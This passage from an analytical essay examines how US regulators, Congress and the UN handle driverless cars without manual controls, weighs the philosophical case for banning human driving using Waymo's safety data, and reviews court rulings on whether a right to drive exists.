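A manufacturer that does not want to wait can apply for a temporary exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox's vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes and mirrors, from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the standards.

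The exemption also gives the federal government a continuing say in how the vehicles run. Zoox starts under an "operational authorisation" and can ask NHTSA to widen it as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* predicts that other applicants will face the same arrangement.

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and has not asked for an exemption. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, has said the 2,500-vehicle limit would not apply. NHTSA opened an audit on September 3, the day the first Cybercabs carried paying passengers in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as about 1,000 and includes in the audit's scope how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the car. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, believes the Cybercab does not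 comply under any reasonable reading of the standards, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

Brooks seems to have the stronger argument about the brake pedal. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the existing brake requirements apply until a final rule takes effect. Zoox thought it needed an exemption from them, and NHTSA would have little reason to remove the pedal requirement if it did not apply to such cars. Tesla's confidential reply to the agency may contain an answer. Tesla can also point out that NHTSA has let its cars keep running, and the company has since expanded to Dallas and plans to start in Miami on December 10.

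The Cybercabs in NHTSA's audit were few enough that a single year's exemption would have covered them. Tesla presumably wants to build far more, and self-certification also spares it the federal conditions that Zoox accepted. If Tesla loses, it could still apply for an exemption, because NHTSA decided in July to let exemptions cover vehicles already built.

A private buyer has more to worry about. If the woman in Austin buys a Cybercab and NHTSA concludes that it never complied with federal standards, the usual remedy is for Tesla to repair it, replace it or refund the price. Tesla removed the rolling-stop function with an over-the-air update, but an update cannot add a brake pedal. NHTSA might also issue a final rule first, which would make the dispute largely irrelevant for new cars.

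### Congress and the United Nations

Congress has considered settling the matter by statute but has not done so. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would let manufacturers remove manual controls and require them to maintain a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe). It would also override many state laws on automated vehicles. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against that draft.

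One of the bill's less noticed provisions concerns cars that still have a steering wheel. The House Energy and Commerce Committee memo *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) says the bill would authorise a manufacturer to "disable certain driving controls" related to the performance of an automated vehicle. Depending on the final wording, an owner's steering wheel could be disabled while the system drives.

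A separate highway bill with rules for driverless lorries cleared a committee in May, but the full House never voted on it. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) expects another short extension of the current law, which would leave the negotiations to the Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the SELF DRIVE Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House that the Democrats will control.

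The UN's June 2026 amendments to its existing vehicle regulations use a new "category X" for vehicles with no manual mode. According to a drafting record from GlobalAutoRegs, an automated vehicle outside that category follows the ordinary rules while a person drives it and the special rules while the system does. This avoids a weakness of the American approach, in which a vehicle with any usable driving controls must always meet every rule written for human drivers.

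That weakness could discourage companies from adopting a useful compromise, a small joystick that would let a firefighter move a robotaxi at walking pace. If an occupant could use the joystick for sustained steering, it would probably count as a manual control, and the company would have to fit the pedal, mirrors and wipers as well. NHTSA could solve this with an exception for low-speed emergency controls.

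### The argument for banning human driving

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made the best-known case for a ban on human driving in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017). They argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, and that once the cars pose less risk to third parties, it should be illegal for people to drive. Nobody would let a company sell a robot that drove as erratically as a drunk person, and they think the law should treat human drivers the same way once they compare that badly with the available machines.

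The argument for an actual prohibition can be set out like this:

1. Automated cars will put other people at much less risk than human drivers do.
2. Someone who then drives by hand exposes others to a serious risk that they could easily avoid.
3. The state may forbid people to impose serious, avoidable risks on others who have not agreed to them.
4. Milder measures cannot make human driving nearly as safe.
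5. A ban would cost people less than the harm it prevented.

The argument covers only systems that need no supervision. Sparrow and Howard expect systems that rely on human supervision to be dangerous when ordinary people use them, and the evidence on how slowly people take over control supports this expectation.

### How far Waymo's record supports it

The best evidence for the first premise is Waymo's own analysis, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over more than 270 million driverless miles. The result depends on that benchmark, which Waymo has built from police-reported crashes in the areas where its cars drive and raised to allow for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so a full correction multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. If Waymo made that correction and none was needed, the reduction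 would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Another objection is that a ban would also stop careful, sober drivers, while the benchmark includes drunk ones. Alcohol-impaired drivers were involved in about 30% of American road deaths in 2023. Even if they also caused 30% of injury crashes, an assumption that favors human drivers, removing those crashes from the benchmark on top of the first adjustment would still leave Waymo with about 62% fewer injury crashes. In 2024, Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and colleagues, some of them from Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models with modern safety systems.

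The most relevant figure for risk to other people comes from an older study. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's involvement in these studies calls for some caution, but American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's crash count.

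The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the 2023 American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been involved in crashes that killed about three or four people. Counts that small vary mostly by chance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars would include his, even though the Waymo did nothing wrong.

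The most important limit of these figures is where the miles were driven. Waymo operates mainly in large cities with mild winters, and California has barred it from freeways since November, so the figures are little evidence of how its cars would handle an icy farm road in Minnesota. They also cover only one company. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride, another driverless car developer, after crashes in Texas that involved lane changes and stationary objects.

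The first premise is therefore very probably already true for Waymo on the city streets it serves. It remains unproven for most other companies and roads, which is enough to rule out a general ban today but is not an argument against one in principle.

### Whether a safety gap justifies a ban

In *Should Manual Driving Be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020), Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll, who had earlier argued for a mandatory ethics setting, dispute the argument that manual driving should be banned because automated cars are safer. The existence of a safer option does not by itself show that a risk is too high. A heavy pickup truck is more dangerous to pedestrians than a small hatchback that could make most of the same trips, and no country bans pickups for that reason. Societies generally set a level of risk they will tolerate and leave people free below it. If human driving is acceptable now,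 it does not become more dangerous because a safer alternative exists.

Sparrow and Howard have a good answer, which is that people's tolerance of a risk depends partly on the alternatives. People accepted road deaths because there was no other way to get the benefits of cars. Doctors who used unsterilised instruments were not at fault before anyone knew how to sterilise them, but they were afterwards. The level of acceptable risk can fall when the risk becomes easier to avoid, so the dispute depends largely on how much people would lose by giving up driving.

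The benefit of a ban also depends on how many people still drive when it starts. The table assumes that 40,000 Americans would die on the roads each year if people did all the driving, and that Waymo's 82% reduction would hold for deaths, which is optimistic.

| Share of miles that people drive | Deaths a year | Deaths a full ban would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | 32,800 |
| 50% | 23,600 | 16,400 |
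| 20% | 13,760 | 6,560 |
| 5% | 8,840 | 1,640 |

A ban would save the most lives when almost everyone still drives, which is when it would be hardest to impose. It would save far fewer once only enthusiasts still drive. Some of the lives saved would be the drivers' own, which don't count in an argument about risk to others. Even so, the figure in the last row is still more than four times the 360 lives a year that NHTSA expected its emergency braking standard to save.

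The fourth premise looks like the weakest. Carmakers could use the same sensors and software to protect a human driver. The owner would steer, and the car would intervene only to avoid running a red light or hitting a cyclist. Speed limiters and emergency braking already do parts of this, and detecting impaired drivers remains the difficult part. Nobody has shown how close a human driver with this protection could come to Waymo's safety record. A government considering a ban would need to find that out first, because this kind of car would keep much of what people value in driving.

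### What drivers would lose

In *Why We Drive* (2020), the philosopher and motorcycle mechanic Matthew Crawford defends driving as a skill through which people exercise judgement and responsibility. Losing that would be a real loss, but it is a weak reason to put others at risk. People who love driving could still do it on private tracks, much as people still ride horses.

The freedom to go where one likes matters to many more people. In principle, a ban on manual driving would remove only the tactical and operational decisions, and the owner would still choose the trip. But today's products also limit the choice of trip. A Cybercab owner can travel only inside Tesla's service areas, so if the law also took away her right to drive another car, Tesla would decide which towns she could visit by car. A ban would be much easier to defend if the law also required companies to carry people wherever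 public roads go.

The average American car is more than twelve years old. Someone with a paid-off 2014 saloon who had to switch to a Cybercab would pay $29,990, plus $3,588 a year for the subscription. Shared taxis might be cheaper for people who drive little, but probably not for a plumber with a van full of tools. Covington reported that groups representing blind and disabled Americans supported Zoox's exemption. Driverless cars can help people who cannot drive without a ban on human driving.

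About a fifth of Americans live in rural areas, where about two-fifths of road deaths occur. Safer driving would help most there, but companies have the least reason to offer automated cars there because customers are few and far apart. Dirt tracks, livestock and missing lane markings add technical problems. This is a stronger argument against a national ban on human driving than against a local one. A city could reserve its centre for automated cars, as some motorways already exclude bicycles and tractors, without affecting rural drivers elsewhere.

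An automated car needs to record its surroundings and know its route, and a company that manages it can keep this data. Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA's support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026) reports that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents American lorry drivers, wrote to Congress on December 4 that autonomous vehicles put personal privacy at risk and have security weaknesses. The association has an interest in slowing driverless lorries, but the concern is sound. Modern cars with steering wheels also collect a good deal of data, but a ban on manual driving would prevent owners who dislike the terms from driving an old car instead.

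The same is true of a suspended account or a company that goes out of business. When Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in November, other drivers kept using the freeways. If human driving had been illegal and Waymo had been the main provider, a software problem in California could have closed much of the network.

San Francisco has seen on a small scale how driverless cars might behave in a disaster. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that power-outage malfunctions and traffic jams on July 4 drew public scrutiny to the city's driverless cars. During a large power cut in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The company said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers came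 late.

Human drivers also cause chaos in a power outage, but they do not all wait for the same office, and in an evacuation a shared delay could be deadly. The brake proposal already requires a vehicle to be able to stop without an outside command. A government that banned human driving should at least require cars to be able to finish a trip without an outside command too, and should test this with the phone network switched off.

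### Keeping a wheel in private cars

These replies support a more modest rule than a permanent right to drive everywhere. Privately owned cars could keep some manual controls even if their owners rarely used them.

Unlike a taxi passenger, a car's owner may need a steering wheel to reverse up to a trailer, park in a muddy field or move the car off a flooding street after the software has failed. The car should also remain usable if its manufacturer drops the subscription service or closes. DeMattia adds that emergency crews could move a stranded robotaxi themselves if it had a wheel. Morrison has pointed out that crews may have few people to spare, but even one firefighter who can move a car ten metres would help.

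Manual controls also have drawbacks. They take up space and cost money, and a frightened or drunk occupant may grab them. Someone who has not driven for five years may drive dangerously when the software fails. A carmaker could reduce these risks by letting a person take control only when the car is stationary, and then limiting its speed. That would be enough in a field or on a flooded street, but not in a long evacuation, when the owner would need full speed and some recent practice.

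The case for a steering wheel is weak in taxis, because the company can send staff and a passenger can take another car. The case is fairly strong in private cars as long as driverless services cover only parts of a few cities. NHTSA's proposals would allow, but not require, manufacturers to sell private cars without controls, and buyers who want a wheel can choose a car that has one for as long as carmakers find it worth offering.

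### Whether the law recognises a right to drive

American courts protect a right to travel but do not treat driving as part of it. The Supreme Court held in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. In *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915), it had already allowed states to require drivers to register their cars and get licences.

The clearest ruling on the difference between a right to travel and a right to drive is *Miller v. Reed* (1999). California refused to renew Donald Miller's licence because he would not give his social security number, which he objected to on religious grounds. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no fundamental right to drive. Losing one means of transport did not take away his right to travel, since he could still go by bus, by plane or as a passenger in someone else's car.

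People who deny that they need a licence often quote a Virginia case, *Thompson v. Smith* (1930), in which the court described driving on the highways as a common right. In the same judgment, the court accepted that a city may require driving permits, but it rejected a rule that let the police chief revoke them at his own discretion.

Drivers have procedural protection. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia threatened to suspend the licence of an uninsured clergyman after a child on a bicycle rode into his car. He needed to drive to serve three rural communities. The Supreme Court held that a licence can become essential to earning a living, so the state had to give him a hearing on whether he might be liable before taking it away. This protects individuals from unfair decisions about their own licences, but a law ending human driving for everybody would not be that kind of decision.

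European law comes a little closer to recognising an interest in driving itself. In *Malige v. France* (1998), a case about penalty points for speeding, the European Court of Human Rights called the right to drive very useful in everyday life and for work. It held that losing points was serious enough to count as a criminal penalty, so the driver was entitled to a fair hearing. It found that France had provided one. As in *Bell*, the court did not ask whether a state could abolish licences.

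German constitutional law offers the most promising ground for challenging a ban on human driving. The Basic Law protects a general freedom of action, which the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1989 to include riding a horse in the forest. It would very probably include driving too. But the state may restrict this freedom if the restriction is proportionate, and in the 1989 case the court let the state confine riders to marked paths. A German government that banned human driving would therefore have to show that milder measures could not achieve nearly as much, and this is the part of the argument for a ban with the least evidence. An American legislature would probably need to show only that the ban was a rational way to save lives.

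In the United States, the reasoning in *Miller v. Reed* depends on people having another way to travel. If Texas banned human driving in Austin, a resident could take a driverless taxi instead and would probably lose a lawsuit challenging the ban. The same ban in a county with no buses or driverless service would in effect stop people from leaving home, so a court would have much more reason to treat it as a restriction on travel.
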